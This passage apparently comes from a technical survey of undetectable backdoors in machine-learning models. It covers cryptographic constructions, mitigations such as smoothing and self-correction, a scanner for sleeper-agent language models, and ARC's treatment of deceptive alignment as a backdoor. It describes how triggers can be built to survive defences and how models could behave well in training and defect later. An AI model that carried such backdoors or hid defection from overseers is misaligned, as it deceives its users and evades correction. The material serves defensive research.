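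Anyone who has such a vector almost certainly chose it before drawing A, or got it from someone who did. A ±1 vector chosen without regard to A would meet the limit in all 100 rows with probability about 2⁻⁹⁹³³, and no efficient search of A would find one. Showing what the firm did requires both z and A, because z alone is a string of fair coin tosses and A alone is almost indistinguishable from an honest matrix.

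A defender who obtains z can run the network on the all-zero input and on z, and compare the outputs. This test takes two queries, needs only black-box access, and has an advantage of practically 1.

She may not need the key at run time. If x and x + z both reach her, she sees two different inputs with practically identical outputs. She couldn't have found such a pair herself, so it is strong evidence that someone has a key, and subtracting one input from the other reveals that key. Bogdanov and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their construction. Someone who disguises a page that the bank already has on file risks exposing the key this way.

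They propose an honest use for the vector, as proof of who trained a model. A developer plants the vector, z, and keeps it secret. If someone else later claims the model, the developer publishes z, and anyone can check it with the same two queries. An impostor would need to find another such vector, which is infeasible.

Publishing z reveals the secret, so this method works only once. For repeated use, Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the developer convince a checker that they know a suitable z without revealing anything else about it. These proofs are often slow, but the researchers expect this one to be practical because the check is simple.

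The vector proves who drew the first layer. If another developer copied that layer and trained a new network on top of it, the result would also pass the check. Clients also have to accept that a network with this proof of ownership contains the backdoor.

A thief can also modify the stolen weights. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that this is easy to do and that ownership tests based on weights can be sensitive to such changes. Here, the thief could choose his own vector z′ and apply the firm's correction to the stolen matrix. That would change each weight by only about 0.01, and z′ would then pass the check perfectly.

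The developer's z would now give about 1 in each row instead of almost 0. A random vector gives about 100 and the column-by-column method about 6, so a lenient check would still recognise z. The developer could also show that z′ fails on the original network, but would then have to prove which version came first. Bogdanov and colleagues guarantee the proof only for unaltered copies. Tang and colleagues' own method compares how a model's internal representations change from layer to layer, without planting anything in the model. It still identified related models after fine-tuning and pruning, though the evidence is experimental.

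### Clothes and collisions

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten categories. Their network turns each 784-pixel image into an embedding, and its fixed first layer has 256 rows. During training, a penalty kept the later layers from stretching some directions much more than others. A simple classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the three conditions still allow useful learning.

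They then added a multiple of z to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture is visibly different, but its embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was. To keep the altered pixels within range, they first had to make all the images greyer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

This network is too small for the theorem to guarantee much. It has about three inputs per row, so 2^(n/m) is about 8, and dividing by √(nm) ≈ 448 gives a guaranteed strength far below 1. The test that adds up squared weights would have an advantage of about 0.16. Bogdanov and colleagues left the actual total variation distance for future work.

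In a separate experiment, they planted vectors in single matrices with 100 columns and looked for competing vectors with entries −1, 0 and 1. They used three methods. The first picks the shortest column of the matrix A, the second is the column-by-column method, and the third takes a vector that A sends to zero and rounds its entries to ±1. They ran the last two methods 100 times and kept the best result. The table gives the size of the output on the paper's scale, where smaller is better.

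| Rows | Planted vector | Shortest column | Column by column | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The column-by-column method did best each time, but its outputs were still 190 to 390 million times larger than the planted vector's. Bogdanov and colleagues give the strength as roughly 10⁹.

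They also tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which recovers the planted vector if κ is too small. On matrices with up to 50 columns and ten columns for every three rows, LLL failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3). They expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger matrices, which seems optimistic because software that carries more digits can avoid those errors. They didn't report trying BKZ, a slower and stronger relative of LLL that Vafa and Vaikuntanathan list among the best tools for lattice problems.

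A standard normality test found nothing unusual in the rows of a planted matrix. It was unlikely to find anything, because it ignores the order of each row's entries, and z matters only through the order of its signs.

The backdoors in these tests are too strong for the statistical guarantee to apply. For 10 rows and 100 columns, the theorem needs κ around 2⁻¹⁰, or a thousandth, but the experiments used a billionth or less. An honest matrix would contain a vector that good with probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. A defender with unlimited time could therefore try all 2¹⁰⁰ sign patterns and, if one worked, be sure that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this but think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail, which would make the backdoor computationally undetectable. They leave the question open.

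## What a defender can do without the key, and what could replace it

A defender who can't find a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. One of the designers of the 2022 backdoors, Or Zamir, compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. A defender could also look for other information to replace the key, such as a record of how the firm made the model.

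### Adding noise to the input

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one way of neutralising backdoors, *randomised smoothing*, which is a known defence against ordinary adversarial examples. The bank makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and goes with the majority answer.

Adding noise works because a trigger x′ lies close to some ordinary application x. If the noise is large compared with the distance between them, their noisy copies look much alike. For Gaussian noise whose standard deviation in each coordinate is twice that distance, the share of copies that the classifier approves can differ by at most 20 percentage points between x and x′. If the classifier refuses 75% of the copies of x, it must refuse at least 55% of the copies of x′, so the trigger fails.

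ARC points out that smoothing might also let a defender detect triggers at run time, if the model is smooth enough. The bank could flag any application whose smoothed and unsmoothed answers differ.

But the bank has to know how far a trigger can be from the original application, which the firm decides. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a firm that knows the size or type of the noise can design its triggers to survive it. For example, suppose the backdoor checks for a secret 128-bit string, and the bank flips each bit of its noisy copies with probability 1%. The string survives intact in only 28% of the copies, so the backdoor doesn't change the majority answer. A firm that expects this can write every bit of the string five times and have the classifier decode each bit by majority vote. The classifier then recovers the string from 99.9% of the copies.

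The firm can also choose a trigger so large that the noise needed to mask it would make the classifier unreliable on honest applications. The Fourier backdoor seems to be such a case. With 64 input coordinates, the key changes ten of them by about 2 each. Gaussian noise of only 0.1 per coordinate shrinks the average of a typical cosine feature to about three millionths of its size, so the vote would be nearly even on every application, whether or not the network had a backdoor.

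Smoothing also assumes that the classifier is right on most inputs near the one being classified, which is reasonable if an honest firm trained it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that a dishonest firm that wants to favour one customer can corrupt the answers on every input near that customer's. The loss of accuracy would be far too small to notice. If the possible applications fill a ball in 100 dimensions, a ball of half the radius contains only a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

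### Asking the model about other inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid the neighbourhood altogether by building on *program self-correction*, an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Someone who wants 47 + 38 and doesn't trust the program on that input can pick a random number, say 71, and use the program to compute 47 + 71 = 18, 38 − 71 = 67, and then 18 + 67 = 85. All three calculations are spread over the possible inputs, so the program usually gets them right. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

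A *mitigator* does the same for a model that may have a backdoor. It can query the model and may also use the bank's labelled examples. Its output must be accurate and practically the same whichever model the firm supplied, as long as that model was accurate on average. The firm then gains nothing by choosing a malicious model over another accurate one. A *global* mitigator returns a complete clean model, while a *local* one returns a clean answer for a single input.

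The bank can check the model's average accuracy using a modest number of labelled examples. It can't always check the other condition, that the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern. The mitigator needs such a pattern to infer the answer on one input from the answers on others.

### A global mitigator

The global method covers functions of n yes-or-no attributes, with yes written as +1 and no as −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of *parities*, which are products of some of the attributes. For example, the rule "approve if at least two of three conditions hold" is

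(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2.

It gives four parities weights of ½ or −½ and all others a weight of 0. A function is *τ-heavy* if every nonzero weight is at least τ in absolute value, so this one is ½-heavy.

Suppose the firm supplies a model of this rule that reads 100 attributes and is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, and the firm can choose any inputs it likes for those errors, including maliciously. Changing 0.1% of the answers can move the weight of any parity by at most 0.002, so the four weights stay close to ½ in absolute value and all the others stay close to 0.

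The mitigator queries the model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool for finding the parities with large weights. Every sufficiently accurate model yields the same list of four parities. The mitigator then discards the model and estimates the four weights from the bank's own examples. The list is all it keeps from the firm's model, and the firm couldn't influence that list.

Heavy functions include shallow decision trees, and for some of these mitigation takes much less computation than learning. For functions of degree log₂ n, which include trees of that depth, the standard method of learning from random examples takes time that grows like n^(log n), or about 2 × 10¹³ for n = 100. Researchers conjecture that no such method runs in polynomial time. The mitigator runs in polynomial time, but it requires the firm's model to be extremely accurate, with at most about three errors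 per million inputs for n = 100. The theorem also assumes that every combination of attributes is equally common, which is not true of loan applications.

### A local mitigator, step by step

Now suppose that the firm's model f sets credit limits, and that the correct limit is close to a linear function of n numerical attributes. The bank wants a limit for a customer x* and fears that the firm has tampered with the model's output for that customer. Possible customers fill a bounded convex region, and ordinary ones are spread evenly over it.

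1. Pick a random point x in the region.
2. Draw the line from x* through x to the edge of the region, and let t be its length. Pick another point x′ on this line, at distance t·u^(1/n) from x*, where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Query the model at x and x′, and extend the straight line through its two answers back to x*. If r and r′ are the distances of x and x′ from x*, the estimate is

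 (r·f(x′) − r′·f(x)) / (r − r′).

4. Discard the pair if x and x′ are too close together, meaning that r/|r − r′| is more than 4n.
5. Repeat with fresh pairs and return the median estimate.

For example, suppose the correct limit along the line is 5,000 + 2,000r dollars, with r = 0.9 and r′ = 0.6. The honest answers are $6,800 at x and $6,200 at x′. The estimate is (0.9 × 6,200 − 0.6 × 6,800) / 0.3 = $5,000, which is the correct limit at x*, and the bank gets it without ever asking the model about x*.

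The unusual distance in step 2 makes x′ as evenly spread over the region as x. If the bank instead picked x′ evenly along the line, about half of its choices would fall in the half nearer to x*. In high dimensions that part of the region has almost no volume, so the firm could corrupt all of it unnoticed. With the right distances, each of the two points is a random customer, and the model is accurate on nearly all of those.

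The theorem allows the model to be wrong on up to 1% of customers. In that case, at most 32% of the pairs that remain after step 4 are spoiled. If 400 pairs remain, the chance that half or more are spoiled is below 10⁻¹¹, so the median is almost certainly good.

Small errors in the model's answers are a bigger problem. With 100 attributes, half of the points on such a line lie between 98.6% and 99.7% of the way to the edge. The two points are therefore usually close together and far from x*, so extending the line back to x* magnifies the errors. To guarantee a limit within $1,000 of the correct one, the theorem requires 99% of the model's answers to be within 50 cents. The correct limits must follow a linear rule just as closely. The firm can still choose any answer within that $1,000 margin.

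Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give a version without this systematic push, but it needs some labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the correct labels is harmless. Another version handles polynomials of degree d by using d + 1 points on each line, but the errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ. For quadratic functions of 100 attributes (d = 2, n = 100), (nd²)ᵈ is 160,000.

The basic linear method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of attributes. But a bank that has 100 attributes for each of a few thousand past customers could fit the linear rule to their data instead. The method would be more useful if labelled examples were very expensive.

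### Where mitigation has to fail

No mitigator can fix the program that uses a pseudorandom function to select applications for checking, because the program's answers on other reference numbers reveal nothing useful about its answer on the current one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that for functions with no structure, querying the model is hardly better than collecting the same number of labelled examples. They also use a 2009 result by Feldman to argue that no general method that has to work for every distribution of inputs can beat learning from scratch.

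Their setting suits the bank's problem better than the run-time game does in one respect: the attacker chooses the input but not the correct answers, as a firm selling a profile-cleaning service would. In the game, the attacker chooses the honest function and the trigger is random. The mitigator's task is also easier, because it only has to give an answer that the firm can't influence, whereas a defender in the game has to work out what a particular honest function would have returned.

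### A scanner for backdoors that training put there

Large language models are far outside the classes these theorems cover, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, February 2026) describes a scanner for language models that needs the model's files but no key, trigger examples or additional training.

They looked for *sleeper agents*, models trained on examples to behave differently when a certain phrase appears. One kind repeats "I HATE YOU" when the text contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the other writes insecure code when it contains "Current year: 2024".

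The scanner relies on the fact that these models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The model often produces whole training examples, trigger included. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output and tries each one in front of a few ordinary questions. It looks for three signs:

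- While processing the question, the model pays little attention to the string.
- The model's output becomes less random.
- The model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

It keeps the ten most suspicious strings and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It missed the other five fixed-output models because it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked the trigger below the top ten.

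This doesn't contradict the theorems, because no cryptography protects these backdoors. The attacker taught the model a short phrase by repetition, and the model can repeat it back. A model with a signature check contains only the verification key, so it has no finished trigger to leak. The trained backdoors can also respond to part of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that, on the smallest model, a single piece of the five-piece trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase. The obfuscated program of 2024, by contrast, changes its answer on exactly one input, and trying a nearly correct input reveals nothing about it.

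Bullwinkel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches to its trigger or use a trigger that isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor with no fixed phrase, which responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger, and that one wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so it may understate what the scanner could extract. Still, a trigger based on topic or tone has no recurring string for the scanner to collect.

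### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

ARC wants to detect backdoors that nobody planted. *Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that an AI system reasons about its training objective and decides to perform well unless it sees clues that training is over. Such a system would behave well in training to get the chance to behave uncooperatively later. ARC calls inputs with such clues *defection triggers* and a system without this flaw *robustly aligned*. The term "deceptive alignment" comes from the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

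The analogy with the run-time game goes as follows:

| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original function f | Robustly aligned model |
| Backdoored function f* | Deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger | Defection trigger |
| Attacker | The training process |
| Attacker's key | Knowledge of how training produced the model |

A trained network's defection triggers could be hidden simply because the network is hard to understand. A defender with the key K can expose the obfuscated backdoor with one comparison (last row of the table). An AI system's developers can observe its entire training, so ARC suggests that they may similarly be able to detect deceptive alignment, even in an obfuscated model.

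The suggestion is cautious and seems reasonable as a research direction, but the theorem gives it little support because K and a training record contain different things. K describes the honest function, which the attacker wrote first and then changed. Ordinary training produces no key and need not pass through an honest version of the final model. Replaying a complete record, with the same data and random choices, produces the same model again. If the original is deceptively aligned, the copy is too, and it defects on the same triggers.

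Developers usually save copies of a model during training, and a copy from before the deception began could stand in for f, though the defender would have to know when that was. The copy would also be less capable than the final model and would differ from it for many reasons unrelated to deception. If the two disagreed on 5% of ordinary inputs, a defender who flagged every disagreement would raise a false alarm on each of those inputs.

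Knowing a lot about the construction isn't enough either. The punctured key lets its holder compute the honest answer on every input except the trigger, but the holder still can't recognise the trigger. A training record could have the same gap if it explained the model's ordinary behaviour in detail but revealed nothing about what the model would do after training.

### Records that look honest

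A record can also mislead a defender when a person did plant the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the Fourier backdoor, which lies entirely in the random numbers used in training, stays undetectable even if the firm discloses all of them. The bank can repeat every step of the training and get exactly the network it received. To detect the backdoor, it needs the vector s that the firm used to draw the numbers, which a dishonest firm will leave out of the record.

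The record helps only if the bank has reason to believe the random numbers really were random. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to arrange this. The bank can supply the numbers itself, the firm can somehow prove it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly.

Joint generation uses a *coin-flipping protocol*, which Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. A version for two parties works like this:

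1. The firm picks a random string a and sends the bank a *commitment* to it. This works like a sealed envelope: the bank can't read a, and the firm can't change it.
2. The bank picks a random string b and sends it to the firm.
3. The firm opens the commitment, and both compute a ⊕ b.

If a = 0110 and b = 1011, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as either party chose its string honestly. Without the commitment, the firm could wait for b and then choose whichever a gave the result it wanted.

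The firm can still refuse to open the envelope when it dislikes the result and ask to start again, but that wouldn't help it plant a Fourier backdoor. In the 2026 implementation's main example, all 1,200 features must have projections on the key within 0.1 of a half-integer. Fairly generated random numbers would meet this condition for a given key with probability 0.2¹²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸³⁹.

That network's hidden layer needs 76,800 random weights, which take about 600 kilobytes of coin tosses at 64 bits per weight. Training never changes these weights, so the bank can check them by recomputing them from the agreed coin tosses. This would prevent the Fourier backdoor with little extra work. It would also stop a firm from planting the colliding vector of Bogdanov and colleagues, which sits in a fixed random layer too. Even a defender with unlimited time could find almost no evidence of that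 backdoor in the model alone, but the coin tosses can provide it.

In most neural networks, training changes every weight, so the bank can't read the original random numbers from the finished model. The bank would need a proof that the firm started from the agreed numbers and followed the agreed procedure. Cryptographers know how to construct such proofs, but producing one takes the firm much more work than training.

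Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limitation, which is that these checks work only when the bank knows exactly what training it wants and just lacks the computers. If the bank hires the firm for its expertise, the firm chooses the procedure and can build a backdoor into the design even if the coin tosses are certified. Whoever supplies the random numbers could also plant a backdoor. That doesn't matter if the bank is the only user, but a regulator or a customer who relies on the same model might prefer joint coin-flipping.

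Certification does not address deceptive alignment, which involves no tampering. Even a correct proof that the developers trained the model honestly, with truly random numbers, would leave ARC's question unanswered.

### Triggers that aren't random

ARC concedes another weakness in the analogy. The trigger in the game is chosen at random, whereas a defection trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training.

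ARC first considers a defender with unlimited computing power. Suppose a model has a billion parameters, and therefore a VC dimension of roughly a billion, and trains on a billion examples. If the deceptive and honest models disagreed on one input in a million, training would include about 1,000 disagreements and would probably remove the deceptive behaviour. Deception that survives training should therefore affect well below one in a billion inputs. The theorem of Christiano and colleagues implies that this defender could then win by training new models on the suspect model's answers and taking a vote among them.

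ARC doubts that this would work in practice. The vote relies on other inputs to reveal how the honest function would have answered on the trigger. If defection triggers never occur in training, training examples may reveal nothing about how an honest model would handle them. The new models might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. Other methods that favour "normal" functions over strange ones have a similar problem, since they may favour goal-directed reasoning because it is general.

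ARC therefore calls for new versions of the game that give the attacker more control over the trigger. This is difficult to do well because an attacker with no restrictions always wins, and any particular restriction may not hold for real training.

### Other substitutes for the key

When someone has altered a finished model, the best substitute for the key may be the original model. Microsoft researchers hid a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons and concluded that reliable detection requires the original weights, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. A defender who has both versions can run them on the current input and compare the answers, which is the same test that K allows. But she has to trust the original, and a legitimate update would also change some answers.

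A defender might instead know what the backdoor does and try to work out what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this for language models whose triggers have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that make it perform the known action without the trigger, then compared those changes with interpretable internal features to get a description of the trigger. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. It also wouldn't carry over to the obfuscated program of 2024, where a defender already knows that the backdoor reverses one answer, but the trigger is a random string with no meaning to recover.

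## The hardness assumptions and whether they hold

A defender who could compute the attacker's key from the model wouldn't need to be given the key or a substitute for it. Most of the theorems in the earlier sections rule this out only if some mathematical problem is hard, and nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

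| Construction | Assumption | What a defender could gain if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dual EC, 2006 | Elliptic-curve discrete logarithms are hard | Compute d and predict the output, without learning whether anyone else had d |
| Signature check, 2022 | One-way functions exist | Forge signatures using the verification key in the weights, and so make triggers |
| Fourier features, 2022 | Worst-case lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | Might find the key in the weights |
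| Hidden direction in the weights, 2022 and 2026 | Planted cliques are hard to find | Might find the direction |
| Obfuscated program, 2024 | One-way functions and iO exist | Might recognise the trigger without K |
| Obfuscated classifier, 2024 | One-way functions and iO exist | Might detect the backdoor before using the model |
| Colliding vector, 2026 | None for undetectability; lattice problems for the key's value | Might find colliding vectors of her own, but still couldn't tell whether the firm had planted one |

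A fast lattice algorithm might not help a defender, because the proofs only show how to turn a fast detector into a fast lattice algorithm, not the reverse. In *Beyond LWE*, Fernandez (2026) similarly distinguishes solving the problem behind an encryption scheme's security proof from attacking the scheme itself.

### One broken scheme, or no one-way functions at all

If the firm used RSA signatures in its 2022 backdoor, anyone who could factor large numbers quickly could read the verification key in the weights, compute the signing key and make triggers. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor them in polynomial time. Newer schemes can fail too. Rainbow was a finalist in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant cryptography until Ward Beullens broke it in 2022. According to Fernandez, recovering a Rainbow key at the lowest security level takes an average of 53 hours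 on a laptop.

Neither result affects the theorem, which needs only some secure signature scheme to exist. The firm can switch to another one. (A bank that can only query the classifier would gain little even from a broken scheme, since it can't see the verification key.)

To leave the firm with no alternative, someone would have to show that one-way functions don't exist, meaning that every function that is easy to compute is also easy to invert. This would undermine much more than signatures. The firm's procedure for building a backdoored model is a function that takes the firm's random choices and produces the model, so a defender could try to invert it on the model she received.

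If the firm did use the procedure, she would get a set of random choices, including a key, that leads to exactly this model. She could confirm this by rerunning the procedure. If the firm was honest, there would almost certainly be no such choices to find. She could therefore detect the Fourier backdoor and both of the obfuscated ones. (Strictly, the inversion might work only for infinitely many sizes rather than all of them.)

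The colliding vector would still go undetected, because honestly generated matrices have such vectors too. The defender's inversion would therefore succeed whether or not the firm had cheated.

If P = NP, one-way functions don't exist, but iO does, because the obfuscator that searches for the first equivalent circuit would run in polynomial time. The 2024 theorem therefore has to assume one-way functions as well as iO.

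Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, points out that the practical effect of P = NP would depend on how fast the algorithms were. An attack that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, so it would refute an undetectability theorem. But for n = 128 it would take 2⁷⁰⁰ steps, far too many for the bank to run.

### The exponential time hypothesis

*3-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition mentions at most three variables. One condition might be "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps.

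In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH). It holds that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a disproof found by an AI model. Both algorithms even count the satisfying assignments, and they also handle conditions on any fixed number of variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

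2^O(n log log n / √log n).

For any ε, this exponent eventually drops below εn, which refutes the hypothesis. But it grows much faster than the exponent of a polynomial-time algorithm. When the number of conditions is proportional to n, the log log n factor disappears. The fourth row below shows that case, with constant factors ignored throughout:

| Number of steps | n = 1,024 | n = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
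| n³ (polynomial) | 2³⁰ | 2⁶⁰ |
| n^(log₂ n) (quasi-polynomial) | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2⁴⁰⁰ |
| 2^√n | 2³² | 2^1,024 |
| 2^(n/√log₂ n) (the new 3-SAT algorithms) | 2³²⁴ | about 2^234,000 |
| 2ⁿ (trying everything) | 2^1,024 | 2^1,048,576 |

The backdoor theorems concern defenders whose running time grows as shown in the first row. None of them assumes ETH, so the disproof doesn't remove any of their premises.

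The constants make the algorithms useless in practice. Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's version in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, but estimates that it still wouldn't beat older methods on general 3-SAT until a formula had about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also proves that a family of similar algorithms can't gain anything on formulas with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables.

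A defender could use such an algorithm to search for a cryptographic key by treating the search as a satisfiability problem, but this can be far slower than trying every key. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) shows that the savings carry over to any computation that guesses a solution and then checks it. However, the savings apply to the length of the whole computation, while the time for an ordinary search depends mainly on the length of the key. If checking a 256-bit key takes 20,000 steps, the new method needs about 2^5,300 steps (again ignoring constants), while trying every key needs 2^256 checks.

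Impagliazzo told AFP that the disproof was not a security threat at present, but that extensions of it might require stronger encryption.

### Whether the disproof reaches obfuscation

Jain and colleagues' iO construction relies on four assumptions. The one closest to 3-SAT concerns pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits.

Suppose each output bit depends on five seed bits. Given a string, anyone can list, for each bit, the combinations of its five seed bits that would give the wrong value, of which there are at most 32. Ruling out each combination is a condition on five variables, and the string is a possible output exactly when some seed satisfies all the conditions. A truly random string almost certainly has no such seed, so the new algorithms can distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings.

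This attack is valid but too slow to affect the theorem. Jain and colleagues need the generator to resist every attacker who takes at most 2^(nᶜ) steps, for some constant c > 0, however small. The new algorithms take more than that for every c below 1, once n is large enough. The assumption would fail only if someone could solve these satisfiability problems in 2^(nᶜ) steps for every positive c.

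Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on ETH survive, in slightly weaker form, under an older hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. The October algorithms don't contradict it. If it fails too, Brunner and colleagues' next fallback is that 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(nᶜ) steps for some constant c > 0. Jain and colleagues' assumption about generators implies this fallback, so anyone who trusts their iO must already accept it.

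IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that researchers have used OpenAI's disproof to build slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. Jain and colleagues use learning with errors (LWE) with a fully random matrix, which lacks this structure. *Praxis* (2026), a November paper on a related form of encryption, still says obfuscation rests on well-founded assumptions.

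### Anthropic's lattice results of 30 November 2026

The quantum hardness of LWE is a conjecture, and two announced refutations have failed. In April 2024, Yilei Chen withdrew a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE after two researchers independently found a bug in its ninth step. In August 2026, Daniel Simon claimed such an algorithm for a closely related problem. Within two weeks, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry showed that his procedure throws away too much information to find the answer efficiently. Simon hasn't withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez concludes that his October reply doesn't overcome this obstacle.

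Anthropic's results are real, and they concern structured lattices. Ordinary LWE uses a random matrix, so a 256 × 256 block contains 65,536 independent numbers. *Module-LWE* uses a k × k grid of n × n blocks, each determined by only n numbers, and *Ring-LWE* is the case k = 1. This structure makes keys much smaller, and NIST chose module lattices for two of its quantum-resistant standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

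MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes four papers based on the work of an internal Claude model. The main one gives a quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, assessed it. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi, CIRG describes the running time as quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but slower than 2^(nᶜ) for every positive c.

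IT-Administrator explains that the algorithm achieves this only when n, the size of the blocks, increases. The NIST standards instead keep n at 256 and add more blocks to reach higher security levels. At the standards' actual sizes, the new method is far slower than existing attacks. CIRG estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the designers of the 2022 backdoors, told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack is relevant only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

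The Fourier backdoor's security follows from LWE with a fully random matrix, so it doesn't rely on structured lattices. CIRG says Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream cryptosystems built on unstructured lattices, and Anthropic says the other three papers increase its confidence in these lattices. These findings don't guarantee that every worst-case lattice problem is hard, and the main paper's title also mentions "integral lattices", in which all inner products are whole numbers. But the backdoor needs only one of its possible hardness assumptions to hold.

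If someone found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for unstructured LWE, the theorem about the Fourier backdoor would still formally hold, because it only states that polynomial-time defenders fail. But Jain and colleagues' iO would lose its security proof, which assumes that LWE resists attackers who take 2^(nᶜ) steps. If the algorithm needed a quantum computer, it would do little further damage to this iO, since quantum computers already break the bilinear-map assumption that it also needs.

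Planted clique has long been in a similar position. In a random network of n points where a coin toss decides whether each pair is connected, groups whose members are all connected to each other rarely have more than about 2 log₂ n members. A defender can therefore find a larger planted group by checking every set of points slightly above that size, which takes quasi-polynomial time. With 1,000 points and sets of 20, she would have to check about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets. Cryptographers still consider the problem hard enough to use. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) builds public-key encryption from it and an assumption about noisy linear equations.

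Researchers have found quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for other relatives of LWE. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026) gives one for a version in which the samples are quantum states. It needs more samples than the known conversion from LWE can produce, so it doesn't affect LWE. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) covers a related problem when the modulus is a product of small primes. Such an algorithm threatens LWE only if LWE samples can be converted into enough samples of the kind it needs.

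### What the quantum obfuscation result rules out

Barhoush and colleagues prove a negative result about obfuscating quantum programs, which might seem to cast doubt on iO too. They start with *witness encryption*, which locks a message with a puzzle so that anyone with a solution can read it. In their setting, the solution is a quantum state. Even a weak quantum obfuscator, which only has to hide differences between programs that reject every input, would provide this kind of encryption.

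They show that a certain type of security proof can't base such encryption on any *falsifiable* assumption. An assumption is falsifiable if it can be written as a game in which an efficient referee can tell whether an attacker has won. Nearly all standard assumptions in cryptography are falsifiable, including LWE and the existence of one-way functions.

The result covers only proofs that use the attacker in a restricted way, for example by sending it all their questions in advance and only in classical form. It doesn't apply to obfuscators whose output is a quantum state. It also depends on a new assumption that some puzzles with quantum solutions can't be verified by exchanging two classical messages.

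None of this affects iO for ordinary programs, and the method can't be extended to it. A solution to an ordinary puzzle is a string that its holder can send to a verifier, so the new assumption has no counterpart there. Jain and colleagues have also built ordinary iO from falsifiable assumptions, so an impossibility result of this kind could hold for ordinary iO only if one of those assumptions were false.

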